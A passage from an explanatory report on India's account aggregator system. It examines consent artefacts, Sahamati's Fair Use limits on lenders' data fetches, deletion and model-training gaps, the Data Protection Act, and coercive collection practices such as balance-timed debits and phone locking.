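It is unclear who would hear her complaint. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, the new Data Protection Board enforces the Act, while the Reserve Bank regulates aggregators under financial law. The Act also creates its own "consent managers", whose work overlaps with that of aggregators. LiveLaw's *One Function, Two Rulebooks* (2026) compares the arrangement to two guards at two entrances to the same vault.

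If a dispute does reach the Board, the lender has to prove that the consent met the Act's standard. The consent artefact records that the shopkeeper agreed, but to show that she could have refused, the lender would need evidence of how it treats similar applicants who don't share. It could collect that evidence by making each applicant one offer based on her bureau file, then asking for her bank records and making a second offer once it has seen them. The shopkeeper would then know, before deciding whether to share, what she would be offered if she refused.

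## Whether the data stay within the stated purpose

The shopkeeper approves each request for her bank records for one stated purpose. RBI's *Reserve Bank of India (Non-Banking Financial Companies – Account Aggregator) Directions* (2025), the current rules for aggregators, allow a lender to use or disclose the records only as the consent artefact specifies. Whether lenders obey depends partly on how precisely the artefact states the purpose and partly on whether anyone outside the lender would notice a breach.

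### What a consent artefact contains

The Reserve Bank requires each artefact to identify the customer, the records, the purpose and the recipient. It must also carry a creation date, an expiry date, the aggregator's signature and an address for a notice each time someone uses the artefact to fetch data. ReBIT's technical standard adds terms that a computer can check. For the shopkeeper's loan application, the artefact might look like this:

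| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Customer | The shopkeeper, with optional contact details |
| Recipient | The lender |
| Type of account | Bank deposits |
| Consent type | Profile (such as name and address), summary (such as balance) and transactions |
| Purpose code | 103 |
| Purpose text | To process the borrower's loan application |
| Fetch type | One-time |
| Data range | The past 14 months |
| Consent validity | One month |
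| Data life | One month |
| Notification address | A web address for notices of each use |
| Signature | The aggregator's |

Consent validity is the period in which the lender may fetch records, and data life is how long it may use them after that. The shopkeeper should see most of these terms before she approves. Under Sahamati's *Consent Guidelines*, apps should show in several Indian languages who will get the data, why, how often and for how long. Apps can put less important details one tap deeper.

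The purpose appears as both a code and a sentence. Sahamati's templates use five codes from ReBIT's standard: 101 for wealth management, 102 for personal finance tools, 103 for loan and insurance applications, 104 for monitoring and 105 for one-off checks. The codes are broad. In Sahamati's template list, last published in December 2025, code 104 covers a lender watching a borrower's account, a lender chasing an overdue payment, a firm tracking its employees' investments and a credit-rating agency reviewing a company. Software that reads only the code can't distinguish these uses, so the sentence has to state the specific one.

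Some of the listed purposes have little to do with helping people borrow. One template lets a financial firm check the finances of its employees, suppliers and other third parties, and another lets a lender keep monitoring its recovery agents and staff. An employee may find it as hard to refuse such a request as a borrower does.

Each consent artefact may cover only one purpose, according to Sahamati's *Common FAQs on Fair Use Template Library*, so a lender that wants to assess an application and then monitor the loan needs two. Ashwini Kumar Tewari of State Bank of India said that firms take a single consent for everything, which would break this rule.

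### Limits for assessing, monitoring and collecting a loan

A Fair Use template caps the terms in an artefact for a particular use. In May 2024, Sahamati published the three that matter most to borrowers: CT001 for assessing an application (underwriting), CT003 for monitoring a loan and CT035 for collecting an overdue payment.

| | Underwriting (CT001) | Monitoring (CT003) | Collection (CT035) |
|---|---|---|---|
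| Purpose code | 103 | 104 | 104 |
| Records | Deposits, investments, insurance, pensions and GST returns | The same | Deposit accounts only |
| Detail | Profile, summary and transactions | The same | Summary only, for the balance |
| Fetches | One | Five a month | One a day |
| Records in each fetch | 14 months | Six months | One day |
| Consent validity | One month | The loan's term, up to five years | The loan's term, up to eight years |
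| Data life | One month | One month | One month |
| When the lender may fetch | During the application | While the loan is active | When a payment is more than a day late |

A monitoring consent allows up to five data fetches a month, or 300 over five years. Data users, mainly lenders in this case, proposed the limits through industry councils, and a Sahamati committee reviewed and approved them. The stated reason for the monthly limit is that lenders considered five fetches enough to monitor borrowers and plan collection. The councils seem to have asked what lenders could work with, which may be well above the least they need.

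The monitoring purpose is also wider than a borrower would guess. She reads that the lender will monitor her account to verify her ability to repay, but Sahamati (2024) describes the same template as a way to build early-warning signals, adjust credit limits and start collection once a payment is a day late. A lender that sees her income rise could offer her a bigger credit line and argue that this counts as monitoring, though she might consider it marketing.

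Lenders can also use monitoring consent for collection, which weakens the separate collection template. Sahamati (2024) limits collection consent to the account balance because the lender needs only that to decide when to attempt a debit. But a lender that also holds monitoring consent can see what the borrower spent and who paid her, up to five times a month, while it pursues the debt.

Lower-income borrowers may have to share a longer financial history. For "priority sector" loans, which Indian banks must make to groups such as farmers and poorer home buyers, a separate Sahamati template allows 24 months of records instead of 14. It follows a banking-industry circular on home loans. However, the template covers only deposit accounts, since such applicants rarely have investments or GST returns.

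### What a two-month loan allows

Suppose the shopkeeper takes a two-month loan on 1 January 2027, due on 1 March. For loans shorter than a year, Sahamati lets the monitoring consent run up to three months past the loan's term, so that the lender can follow a borrower who pays late. Her consent can last five months, until 1 June, and at five fetches a month the lender can look at her account 25 times.

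Each fetch can reach back six months, so the first could include records from July 2026 and the last could include records up to June 2027. The lender could already have fetched 14 months of records to assess the application. Under the two consents together, it could see 19 months of her transactions for a two-month loan.

If she pays late, a separate collection consent would also let the lender check her balance every day from 3 March, or about 90 times by 1 June. If she pays on time, the purpose of monitoring ends on 1 March, and the lender should stop fetching because the 15 fetches allowed after that date have no justification. If it continues, an aggregator that receives a request in April will find a valid consent, an acceptable date range and fewer than five fetches that month, and will have no record of the repayment.

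### From voluntary limits to automatic rejection

At first, lenders could ignore the templates without consequence. In a circular of 19 May 2024, *Consents Template Library for the AA ecosystem* (2024), Sahamati called on members to adopt them by the end of that month. Nine months later, in *Alignment with Fair Use Template Parameters* (2025), it set a new target of 28 February 2025 and suggested that aggregators build software to spot requests outside the limits. Many data users had still not complied at the end of April, according to Sahamati's *Implementation of Fair Use Templates* (2025). By then aggregators had agreed to reject excess requests automatically, and they began doing so on 1 June 2025.

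Sahamati's *Fair Use Specs*, a technical design it has since retired, explains how such a check can work. The lender attaches a template number to its request. The aggregator looks up the limits and tests each term in turn, so a request might pass on data range and fail on frequency. When the lender later fetches data, the aggregator also counts the fetches the lender has already made under that consent, so a sixth monitoring fetch in one month would fail. Software accepts or rejects the request and sends the lender an error code if it fails.

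When the check began, the templates for monitoring and collection let a consent last as long as the loan, with no maximum number of years, so aggregators had no fixed limit to enforce. Sahamati's *Revision of Consent Validity Limits for Lending Use Cases* (2025) says disproportionately long consents had gone "unchecked". Sahamati added the caps of five and eight years on 14 July 2025.

The caps stop a lender from seeking 20 years of monitoring on a home loan, but they do little to limit monitoring on small loans. Monitoring may last five years or the loan's term, whichever is shorter, but the standard terms in a consent artefact don't include the loan's length. If the lender asked the shopkeeper for a five-year monitoring consent on her two-month loan, an aggregator that knows only the five-year cap would let it through, even though it exceeds the limit by more than four and a half years.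 The consent would allow 300 fetches instead of 25. Adding the loan's due date to the artefact would let aggregators catch this.

Sahamati also leaves the choice of template to the lender. Sahamati's *Fair Use Explained Series Webinar Presentation on Process based B2B Templates* (2026) states that it does not determine whether a use suits a particular firm. Its FAQ tells lenders not to collect data for a loan under the template for personal finance tools, which has different limits. An aggregator can see that a lender chose that template, but not what the lender does with the records afterwards.

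### Conditions that only the lender can check

Several of the most important rules depend on facts that only the lender holds.

| Rule | Who can tell whether the lender obeys it |
|---|---|
| At most five monitoring fetches a month | The aggregator |
| At most six months of records in each monitoring fetch | The aggregator |
| Consent lasts no longer than the cap | The aggregator |
| No monitoring before the lender pays out the loan or after it closes | The lender |
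| Balance checks for collection only when a payment is more than a day late | The lender |
| Deletion when the data life ends | The lender |
| No use for another purpose | The lender |

The Reserve Bank requires the bank that holds the account to verify the consent, its dates and its stated use before releasing records, which provides a second check on the first three rules. Sahamati, however, treats checks against the templates as optional for banks. The shopkeeper's bank might be able to see the loan arrive and the repayments leave, but the artefact doesn't identify which payments belong to the loan.

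The problem is clearest with refused applicants. A lender may ask a shopkeeper for monitoring consent when she applies, before deciding whether to lend. If it refuses her, that consent stays valid unless she cancels it. Sahamati requires the lender to give her the option to cancel, and suggests a link to the aggregator's app. She has little reason to follow the link, since she has just been turned down and may not remember agreeing to monitoring.

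The safer default would be for consent to lapse unless the lender confirms that it has paid out the loan. The lender could also send the aggregator a signed message when a payment becomes overdue and another when the loan closes. Aggregators could then reject fetches made outside those dates, and the signed messages would be evidence against a lender that lied. But aggregators would learn who had borrowed and who had fallen behind, whereas they now know only who requested whose records.

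The borrower can act as a check if someone tells her each time a lender fetches her data. Sahamati makes aggregators responsible for notifying customers regularly, but when it set out this duty in 2024, it had not decided how often. If the shopkeeper, who repaid on 1 March, got a notice on 10 April that the lender had just read her account, she would know something was wrong. But some borrowers will get so many notices that they stop reading them.

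### Deletion

All three templates allow a data life of one month, but Sahamati's documents define the term in two ways. The FAQ defines it as how long the lender can use the data, while the consent guidelines define it as how long the lender can store them. A lender that keeps a statement in an archive for more than a month, without opening it after the month ends, would comply under the first definition but not the second.

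Deleting data limits the damage from a theft. If a lender receives 100,000 statements a month and deletes each one after a month, a thief who gets into its systems finds about 100,000. If it keeps them for five years, the thief finds six million. After a spate of hacks, the Reserve Bank warned in October 2026 of rising cyberattacks on financial infrastructure and asked for proof that lenders were following existing security rules, according to VCCircle's *RBI tightens cyber checks on lenders after spate of hacks* (2026), a Reuters report. An applicant who tries four lenders may leave copies with all four, and encryption in transit does not protect these stored copies.

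The one-month limit on keeping data makes monitoring difficult. To notice that the shopkeeper's takings have dropped, a lender has to compare this month with earlier ones. Under the template, lenders have agreed to fetch only what is new since their last fetch, so a lender that also deletes everything after a month will have no earlier data to compare. It can fetch the earlier months again, which breaks the agreement, or keep the old statements, which exceeds the data life. It can also delete the statements and keep figures calculated from them, such as her average balance in each month.

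The third option is probably the most common, and the templates set no separate limit on such figures. The figures reveal less than a full statement, but even a few can disclose a great deal. For example, a lender might delete the shopkeeper's transactions but keep a note that she paid a clinic every week, the detail she most wanted to hide.

From May 2027, India's data protection rules will require companies to keep personal data and processing logs for at least a year, so that the government can request them for certain purposes. A lender that follows the template and deletes a statement after a month could then break the law. Sahamati says templates may change as the law develops, and it will probably have to decide whether lenders may keep the statement in a locked archive for the remaining eleven months.

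### Training models on borrowers' records

Model training raises a similar difficulty, because a lender learns whether a loan went bad long after it assessed the application. Zhao and Cochran's study, for example, allowed 12 months. If an Indian lender deletes the shopkeeper's statement after one month, it cannot match the statement with the result. To train a model on aggregator data, a lender must keep either the statement or the features it calculated from it.

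None of the 15 templates is for training models. A lender can argue that training is part of underwriting, since it could not assess anyone without a model trained on earlier borrowers' records. The shopkeeper also benefits from those records. The opposing argument is that she consented to the processing of her application, which has ended, and that the model will assess other people. That argument is stronger for an applicant the lender refused. Her records might help correct the selection bias that comes from learning only from approved loans, but she got nothing in return for them.

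If the shopkeeper withdraws her consent after a model has been trained on her records, the lender can delete the records, but the model will still reflect them slightly. In a simple model trained on a million borrowers, one person's effect is negligible, so the model reveals almost nothing about her. Language models like the one Slope trained to label bank transactions are a greater concern because they sometimes memorise text from their training data, which in Slope's case includes the names of the people and firms that customers pay.

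The volunteers at iSPIRT, who drafted the original policy paper on consent, have proposed a separate framework for training models, called DEPA for Training. Institutions would remove identifying details from their records, encrypt them and supply them under a digital contract. Training would take place in a "confidential clean room", a computing environment whose hardware hides the data even from the firm that runs it. Only code that the contract permits could read the data. The framework would also use differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that the finished model would be almost the same whether or not any one person's records were included.

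This would fill some of the gaps in the aggregator system. A contract could specify the model and its use, and the clean room could prove which code had run. The noise would limit what anyone could learn about a particular borrower from the model, but it usually makes the model somewhat less accurate, particularly for small groups. Groups such as seasonal traders, whose credit risk lending models already predict poorly, could lose the most.

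The framework mainly helps institutions that want to train a model on data they don't hold. A lender that has already decrypted the shopkeeper's statement doesn't need a clean room to train on it. Unless regulators required lenders to use one, the framework would give them a safer way to train, but they could still take the easier route of training directly on the data they hold. Removing names is also weak protection for bank records, because someone's payments alone can identify her.

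### Contractors

Many lenders connect to the network through technology service providers, which may also decrypt the statement, calculate features and return a score. The Reserve Bank bars aggregators from outsourcing their core business, but lenders can hire these providers, whose staff or software may then read records that the aggregator cannot.

A provider that works for 50 lenders may handle several applications from the same person. It has an obvious commercial interest in combining them to build a better score, which it could sell to all 50. Combining them would breach the Reserve Bank's rule unless the consent artefacts allowed it, but the lenders might not know. Sahamati's consent guidelines ask apps to list every entity that will have access to the data, so a provider that can read the records should appear by name on the consent screen.

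Sahamati expects providers to make sure that their lender clients follow the templates, which asks a contractor to police the firm that pays it. Lenders' legal responsibility for their contractors is a better safeguard. *Consent Manager under the DPDP Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm ELP, explains that a contractor handling data for another company is typically shielded from liability by its contract with that company. The lender is liable for what happens in its contractor's systems, so it has a reason to inspect them.

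The Reserve Bank's July 2026 draft on data governance would also have lenders appoint data owners, stewards and custodians, according to Business Today's *RBI wants banks to appoint data owners, data stewards, data custodians* (2026). Inspectors would then at least have a named person to ask whether the lender had deleted a statement.

### Evidence that the limits work

Sahamati's main evidence is a fall in traffic. It reports that the network carried 371 million data shares in December 2025 and 287 million in January 2026, although customers approved slightly more consents in January. Its newsletter, *Varta* (2026), puts the fall at 22.5% and attributes it to the Fair Use standards. Traffic stayed near the lower level, at about 290 million shares a month in the spring, according to Sahamati, and 295 million in the autumn.

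Aggregators began rejecting excess requests in June 2025, seven months before the fall, which makes the explanation less convincing. Some may have enforced the limits late, or a few large users may have changed their systems at the turn of the year. The totals also include wealth managers and personal finance apps, which can fetch data far more often than lenders, so the fall may have had little to do with borrowers.

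A count of rejected requests would be more useful. In April 2025 the aggregators agreed to report how far data users had adopted the templates. The January newsletter gives totals for consents, linked accounts, data shares and members, but not rejections. The count would need to be broken down by reason and by lender. A low total could mean that lenders comply, or that the limits are so generous that few requests exceed them.

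Lenders have paid a fee for each fetch since 1 December 2026. If fetches per consent fall sharply while the templates stay the same, lenders were probably collecting more than they needed, though still within the limits.

Existing audits mostly cover the aggregators, but misuse of the data would happen at the lender, after decryption. The Reserve Bank requires an external auditor to examine each aggregator's systems at least once every two years and to send the Reserve Bank a report.

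An auditor could check lenders' monitoring fairly easily with existing records. The aggregator's log lists every monitoring fetch and its date, and the lender's books show when each loan began and ended. Comparing the two would reveal fetches for applicants the lender had refused and for borrowers who had already repaid, without the auditor having to open any bank statements. Testing deletion takes more work. The auditor could apply for loans using accounts that contain unusual transactions, then search the lender's and contractor's systems for those transactions two months later.

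Someone independent would need to commission these audits. Sahamati, the industry body, raised ₹500 million from more than 30 financial institutions in April 2026. It can still enforce rules that its members helped to write, as the automatic rejections suggest, but because it depends on their money, it has less reason to publish results that embarrass them. The Reserve Bank licenses both aggregators and most lenders, so it could demand both sets of records.

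The Fair Use limits also apply only to data that arrive through aggregators, and Sahamati's rough published figures suggest that lenders still get most bank statements in other ways. Tighter limits could push lenders back towards collecting PDFs, passwords and text messages, unless regulators apply similar limits to those methods.

### The data protection Act and a second kind of consent manager

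The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 will add a regulator with power over any organisation that decides how to use personal data, including lenders. PIB, the Indian government's press office, lists purpose limitation among the Act's core principles. The Government of India is phasing in the Act under its *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025).

| Date | What takes effect |
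|---|---|
| November 2025 | Provisions that set up the Data Protection Board |
| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers |
| 13 May 2027 | Companies' main duties, including notices, consent and breach reporting, and the penalties for failing in them |

The older rules under the Information Technology Act of 2000 still apply until May 2027, as the law firm Trilegal (2025) explains. After that, the Board can fine a company up to ₹2.5 billion for failing to take reasonable steps to protect data, and up to ₹500 million for most other violations.

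The Act's consent managers resemble account aggregators. A consent manager is a company that lets people give, review and withdraw consent through one platform, and it owes its duties to them. According to *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (Rijo, 2026), it needs a net worth of at least ₹20 million. The Reserve Bank requires an aggregator to have the same amount in its own funds. But consent managers can cover every kind of personal data, while aggregators handle only financial records.

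SCC Online's *Fragmented Consent and Fractured Rights* (2026), a prize-winning essay, notes that aggregators must follow ReBIT's detailed technical standard, while the new Rules require consent managers to be interoperable without specifying how. It is unclear whether aggregators must also register with the Board. The essay mainly warns that a firm answering to both regulators could be penalised twice for the same breach. For borrowers, the greater danger is that each regulator leaves the case to the other.

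A consent manager must keep its records of consent for at least seven years, according to the essay. These records would help a borrower prove what she agreed to, but they would not show what the lender did with the data. The most useful way the Act keeps data within the stated purpose is therefore by giving the Board power over the lender.

The Board still needs members to use that power. The government advertised for a chairperson and four members in May 2026 but had not finalised the appointments by 14 November, an official told Hindustan Times (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). Consent managers can already apply to register, Rijo notes, but the Board that decides on applications has no named members.

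If the shopkeeper's lender keeps reading her account after she repays her two-month loan on 1 March 2027, the older law will cover the fetches it makes until 12 May, and the new Act will cover those from 13 May. The Reserve Bank's rule against using records in ways the consent artefact does not allow covers all of them. She could complain to the lender and then to the Reserve Bank, but only if a notice from the aggregator had told her that the lender was still reading her account.

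## Pressure on borrowers in repayment and collection

Many Indian lenders can see a borrower's bank account while she repays, and a lender that knows how much money she has can press her harder when she falls behind. Coercion here means using access to a person's data, accounts or phone to force her to pay. A threat to tell her relatives about the debt is coercion, but a text reminder isn't. An automatic debit timed for the day her money arrives is harder to classify, because she agreed to the debit in advance but had no say in the timing.

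### What lenders do with account data after paying out a loan

Most of the lenders that Sahamati surveyed in 2025 used aggregator data to monitor loans, and nearly half used it in collection. Collection is the newer use, and Sahamati's *Prevalent Use Cases in the Account Aggregator (AA) Ecosystem* (May 2025) describes lenders as still taking consents for it and working out their procedures. The document names the same seven lenders for both monitoring and collection, including HDFC Bank, ICICI Bank, Tata Capital and DMI Finance. The benefits it lists for monitoring, such as fewer bad loans, cheaper collection and more successful automatic debits, go mostly to lenders.

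L&T Finance says continuous monitoring has made its collections more targeted. The lender uses more than bank records. Its software looks for early signs of distress in repayment trends, "location drift" and "mobility signals", according to the company's *Risk & Collections Analytics*. A borrower who stops travelling to work might therefore attract the lender's attention before she has missed a payment. The company's AI chief, Debarag Banerjee, says its Nostradamus system looks for improvement in borrowers' finances as well as stress (Republic World, 2026).

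The same data can support gentler methods. Setu, which connects lenders to the aggregator network, describes a system that checks balances before instalments are due and alerts borrowers whose balances are low. This gives borrowers with money elsewhere time to move it. Ignosis, another technology firm, says in *How AA Is Transforming MSME Lending* that lenders can send reminders when money enters an account and spot customers who qualify for a bigger loan.

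Its co-founder Nirav Prajapati argued at an industry event in 2026 that collections need more context and fewer calls. According to Bharat Fintech Summit's *Modernising Collections with Account Aggregator & AI*, the firm looks at a borrower's cash flow, peak balances and salary credits instead of just reacting once a payment is overdue. This is a sales pitch, but fewer calls would help borrowers who dread them.

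### How an automatic debit works

The shopkeeper's standing instruction, or mandate, lets the lender debit her account up to a set amount on a set schedule. On the due date, the lender's bank sends her debit to the clearing system in a batch with others. The system passes it to her bank, which checks that the mandate is valid and she has enough money, then pays or rejects the debit.

The lender learns of a failed debit the same day. According to javajack's *3.K Collections*, a practitioner's guide, the lender usually adds a bounce fee, notifies the borrower and sends the debit again later. The borrower's own bank may charge her too. Under the Payment and Settlement Systems Act of 2007, a borrower whose debit fails for lack of money can also face up to two years in prison if she still doesn't pay within 15 days of a written demand.

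Without bank data, the lender has to guess when to retry a debit. Setu's *AA playbook* includes a mock-up of a lender's screen that uses this data. An instalment of ₹23,450 is due on 26 April, but the borrower has only ₹15,433 on 24 April. The screen shows a warning that the debit may bounce and recommends an "ideal" date for another attempt.

Sahamati's *Consent Template CT035* (2024) allows daily balance checks only once a payment is more than a day late, so a lender that wants to check a borrower's balance before the due date has to use one of its five monthly monitoring fetches.

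Lenders argue that these checks also help borrowers, who avoid fees when debits don't fail. This is true, and the threat of prosecution makes avoiding failed debits more important, but fees are not the only thing at stake.

### Which bill gets paid first

Suppose the shopkeeper owes an instalment of ₹9,000 on the 5th and has only ₹2,000 in her account. The debit fails, and the lender charges her ₹500. On the evening of the 9th, a customer pays her ₹12,000. She plans to spend ₹13,000 the next day, ₹5,000 on rent and ₹8,000 on stock that she can sell for ₹10,000 by the 20th. She would then pay the lender.

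If the lender can see the borrower's account, it will see the ₹14,000 and send the debit before she has paid anyone. Otherwise, it might try the debit again on the 12th.

| | Lender tries again on the 12th | Lender sees the money and tries early on the 10th |
|---|---|---|
| Second debit | Fails | Succeeds |
| Total fees | ₹1,000 | ₹500 |
| Rent | Paid | Paid |
| Profit on stock | ₹2,000 | None, because she can't afford the stock |
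| Her position on the 20th, after the instalment and fees | ₹1,000 in hand | ₹500 in debt |

The well-timed debit saves her a ₹500 fee but costs her ₹2,000 in profit, so she ends up ₹1,500 worse off. If the stock had earned her less than ₹500, she would have been better off with the early debit. The lender can't tell from her balance which case applies, and it has no particular reason to find out.

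The lender is entitled to the money, and the borrower agreed to the debit. But people who are short of money constantly choose which payments to delay, and she loses that choice when the debit is timed to her income. She may know that her landlord will give her another week while her supplier will stop deliveries, or that the lender's late fee is the cheapest penalty she faces.

Matters get worse if she has borrowed from several lenders, because one that waits until the 12th for her sake may find that another took the money on the 10th. Each lender has a reason to check often and debit early, even if they would all recover more by giving her time to restock. A lender that accepts part payments could also take the ₹2,000 in her account on the 5th, which would reduce her debt but leave her nothing for food.

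She has some defences. UPI AutoPay requires notice at least 24 hours before a debit, so she could move her money or pay her supplier first. She could also withdraw her consent to monitoring, or ask customers to pay her in cash. But the lender may treat withdrawn consent as a warning sign, and cash takings would weaken the payment record she needs for her next loan.

### Loan apps and contact lists

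The abuses that made Indian loan apps notorious relied on access to the borrower's phone. Most of the evidence is testimony, including interviews by Ramesh and colleagues with users of instant-loan apps. Several apps requested access to borrowers' phone books, photos and WhatsApp contacts. Some participants later found that lenders were using this information against them.

One man said a lender had sent his photo and details to his friends and relatives, telling them he had not repaid. He lost friends and then his job, and at one point attempted suicide. Others described threats of legal action, repeated calls and visits to their homes, sometimes over debts as small as ₹2,000 (US$27). Lenders also analysed contact lists to work out who was closest to a borrower, but sometimes guessed wrong and harassed people with little connection to the borrower.

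Participants had often been uneasy about sharing this data, but many saw it as a test of honesty. One reasoned that only a person who meant to cheat should be afraid to share. Another compared it to a gold loan, in which the borrower hands over jewellery as security. Like the jewellery, the contact list was valuable to the lender mainly if the borrower failed to pay. But a lender returns the jewellery when the borrower repays, and nobody can be sure that the lender has deleted its copy of the contact list.

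The interviews don't support attributing all of this harassment to unlicensed apps. Ramesh and colleagues recruited people who had used apps from non-bank lenders, and they kept the platforms anonymous. A licensed lender may also use an app or a collection agency that behaves much like an unlicensed one. The study describes how harassment happened, but it had too few participants to show how common it was.

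A bank statement could help a harasser too, since it names the relatives who send a borrower money and the customers who pay her. Using it for harassment would breach the consent under which the lender received it, and would be harder to detect than a lender's request for her contact list, which appears on her phone.

### Rules on phone data and debt collectors

The Reserve Bank's Digital Lending Directions of May 2025, which built on guidelines from 2022, bar lending apps from accessing a phone's contact list, call logs, files or media. Apps may use the camera, microphone or location once, with the borrower's explicit consent, if they need it to sign her up or verify her identity. If a lender's app were the source of "location drift" after that point, this would be hard to reconcile with the rule. The rule would not apply in the same way to location data that collectors record on visits.

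The Directions also generally require borrowers to repay directly into the lender's account, so that an app or agent can't hold the money. Before a recovery agent contacts a borrower, the lender must tell the borrower who the agent is. In a later draft rulebook for non-bank lenders, the Reserve Bank of India (2025) counted a firm that collects on a lender's behalf as the lender's agent. The draft also barred lenders from charging interest on late-payment penalties or treating penalties as a source of revenue.

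These rules bind licensed lenders and the firms working for them. The operator of an unlicensed app can ignore them until the police or an app store intervenes. The Reserve Bank publishes a directory of apps that licensed lenders have reported, which helps borrowers who check it before installing one.

Stricter rules on collection take effect on 1 January 2027, the day the shopkeeper in the earlier example takes out her two-month loan. The Reserve Bank of India's (2026) directions for banks, issued on 6 August, forbid collectors to harass or publicly humiliate a borrower or pester her relatives, friends or co-workers. Collectors may discuss the debt only with the borrower or her guarantor, and may normally call or visit only between 8 a.m. and 7 p.m. Banks must record collection calls, keep the recordings for six months, and avoid staff targets that encourage harsh methods.

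The directions list eight harsh practices, all acts by people, such as threatening a borrower or posting her details online. None concerns when a lender debits an account or how often it retries. A bank must have a policy for borrowers in financial distress that includes documented contact before it escalates a case. A regulator could read this as requiring the bank to speak to the shopkeeper before it takes the ₹9,000 on the 10th, but the text doesn't state that duty.

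### Locking a borrower's phone

From 1 January 2027, the Reserve Bank's recovery rules allow lenders, within limits, to lock the phones of some borrowers who fall behind. The bank published its first draft of the rules in February 2026. In the consultation, respondents asked it to let lenders restrict phones and tablets bought on credit, according to FinTech BizNews' *Lenders Can Disable Functionalities Of Financed Tablet, Phone To Recover Dues* (2026). The bank issued a revised draft in May and settled the rules in August.

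A bank may restrict only a device that its own loan paid for, so it can't lock a phone over an unpaid personal loan. The loan agreement must expressly allow the restriction, and the bank must first send notices explaining what it will restrict.

| Time since the missed payment | What the bank may do |
|---|---|
| Less than 30 days | Send notices, but restrict nothing |
| 30 to 59 days | Restrict functions gradually, but not outgoing calls |
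| 60 days or more | Apply every restriction in the loan agreement, including on outgoing calls |

The bank may not at any stage block incoming calls, text messages or emergency features, or stop the borrower from doing her job. It must lift the restrictions within an hour of receiving the money. Neither the bank nor the firm that supplies the locking software may use the contacts, messages, call logs, photos or location history on the phone. The Reserve Bank of India announced matching directions for non-bank lenders in *RBI Issues Amendment Directions on ‘Conduct of Regulated Entities’* (2026). Those directions matter more here because non-bank lenders make most of the loans for phones and appliances.

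This is coercion as defined above, and the Reserve Bank has chosen to permit a limited form of it. It is milder than what the apps did, because it ends when the borrower pays and nobody else needs to know about the debt. Its supporters can also argue that lenders with some security will offer more phone loans to people without a credit history.

The condition about work is the hardest to apply. A delivery rider needs maps and a delivery app, and a shopkeeper needs the app she uses to confirm customers' payments. A lender that is not allowed to look at the data on a phone will struggle to tell which functions its owner needs, so it would have to ask her or leave most of them unrestricted. In a household with one phone, a restriction also affects people who never borrowed.

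A bank that wrongly restricts a phone, or is slow to restore it, owes the borrower ₹250 an hour, up to the amount of the loan. On a loan of ₹15,000, compensation reaches this cap after 60 hours, so a bank that leaves a phone locked for a month owes no more than one that restores it after three days.

### The exemption for defaulters

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act will give borrowers less protection once they miss a payment. Section 17 exempts the processing of personal data to find out about the finances, assets and liabilities of someone who has defaulted on a loan from a financial institution. For that purpose, the lender doesn't need the borrower's consent under the Act, and the borrower can't use the Act to see, correct or erase the data. The lender must still keep the data secure and is responsible for its contractors.

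The Act takes its definition of default from India's insolvency law, under which a single unpaid instalment counts as default. The shopkeeper would therefore fall under the exemption as soon as her payment was overdue, even if she paid two days later. The definition of a financial institution also covers non-bank lenders.

The exemption applies only if the processing complies with any other law on disclosing information. The Reserve Bank's rules still require a consent artefact before a lender can obtain new statements through an aggregator, and they limit what it can do with statements it has already received that way. If the shopkeeper uploaded her statement as a PDF, the aggregator rules don't apply, and the lender would have more freedom to search it for other accounts or people who owe her money. The exemption doesn't allow the lender to harass anyone it finds.

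There is a reasonable case for some exemption, since a borrower who has hidden assets shouldn't be able to block a search for them by refusing consent. But the Act doesn't distinguish that borrower from one whose payment is a day late. This part of the Act takes effect in May 2027 with the other main provisions.

### Debiting every account a borrower has

In India, a lender can't simply take money from an account that it can see but has no mandate to debit. If a shopkeeper shared records from two accounts but signed a mandate for only one, a collector might know she has ₹9,000 in the other. He can pressure her by mentioning it when he calls, but she still decides whether to pay.

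Nigeria has removed that last step. Under the Global Standing Instruction, which the Central Bank of Nigeria introduced in August 2020, a borrower authorises her bank to recover an overdue loan from her accounts at other participating institutions. The system finds these accounts through her Bank Verification Number, a biometric identifier that links a person's accounts across banks. The central bank's guidelines describe the instruction as a last resort and let lenders recover the loan and interest but not penalty charges.

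The Nigerian system searches the borrower's accounts for the money, so the bank doesn't need to see balances or time its debits. Borrowers can't protect savings from collection by keeping them at another bank, which should make banks more willing to lend. They also can't set aside an account for rent or medicine.

India already has many of the parts needed for a Nigerian-style instruction. Aggregators can find a borrower's accounts by mobile number, and the clearing system can debit accounts at any bank. Indian lenders would also need a mandate covering accounts the borrower hadn't individually chosen. The aggregator network requires her to pick each account she shares, and such an instruction would override that choice.

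### Whether the regulated systems have caused measurable harm

The known cases of severe harm involve contact lists, photos and threats, not aggregator data. For their 2022 paper, Ramesh and colleagues interviewed people who had used loan apps six months to two years earlier. The aggregator network opened to the public in September 2021, so few if any of those loans could have involved it. In a study of one lender, defaults hardly changed after Google banned the collection of call records. This suggests that the lender needed such data less than it thought, although it also approved fewer people.

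No published study seems to have measured how monitoring or balance-timed debits affect Indian borrowers. Lenders and their suppliers report fewer bad loans and fewer failed debits, but these figures measure results for the lender. A successful debit helps a borrower who had forgotten to move money but may hurt one who was about to buy stock or medicine, and the figures don't distinguish between the two.

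Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In the Malawian study of phone loans, borrowers who repaid a day late, with a fee, would have been better off if the phone company had taken the money on time, as a well-timed debit does. But the study provides little evidence about larger loans, where borrowers also need the instalment money for rent and stock.

A lender could run the missing test by randomly assigning overdue borrowers to a second debit either on a fixed date or on the date its software recommends. With the borrowers' consent, researchers could then use their bank records to compare how many failed payments to others, days with an empty account and new loans each group had over the next three months.

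## Use of the same records by the state

Lenders and tax officers both value payment records because a shopkeeper can't easily invent or hide them. Unlike lenders, tax officers usually don't need the shopkeeper's consent to read them.

Suppose customers pay a shopkeeper ₹12,000 a day through her QR code, or ₹4.38 million a year. A lender sees steady sales and may offer her a loan. A tax officer who sees the same total would conclude that she should have registered for GST, which is required once annual turnover passes ₹4 million for goods or ₹2 million for services. If she keeps 8% of her sales as profit, she earns only about ₹350,000 a year.

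The same mistake in reading the records can also help a trader with a lender and hurt him with the tax office. If a lender's software counts the umbrella trader's gifts from his brother as income, his credit score improves, but if a tax officer does so, the gifts bring him closer to the registration threshold.

### The Karnataka notices of 2025

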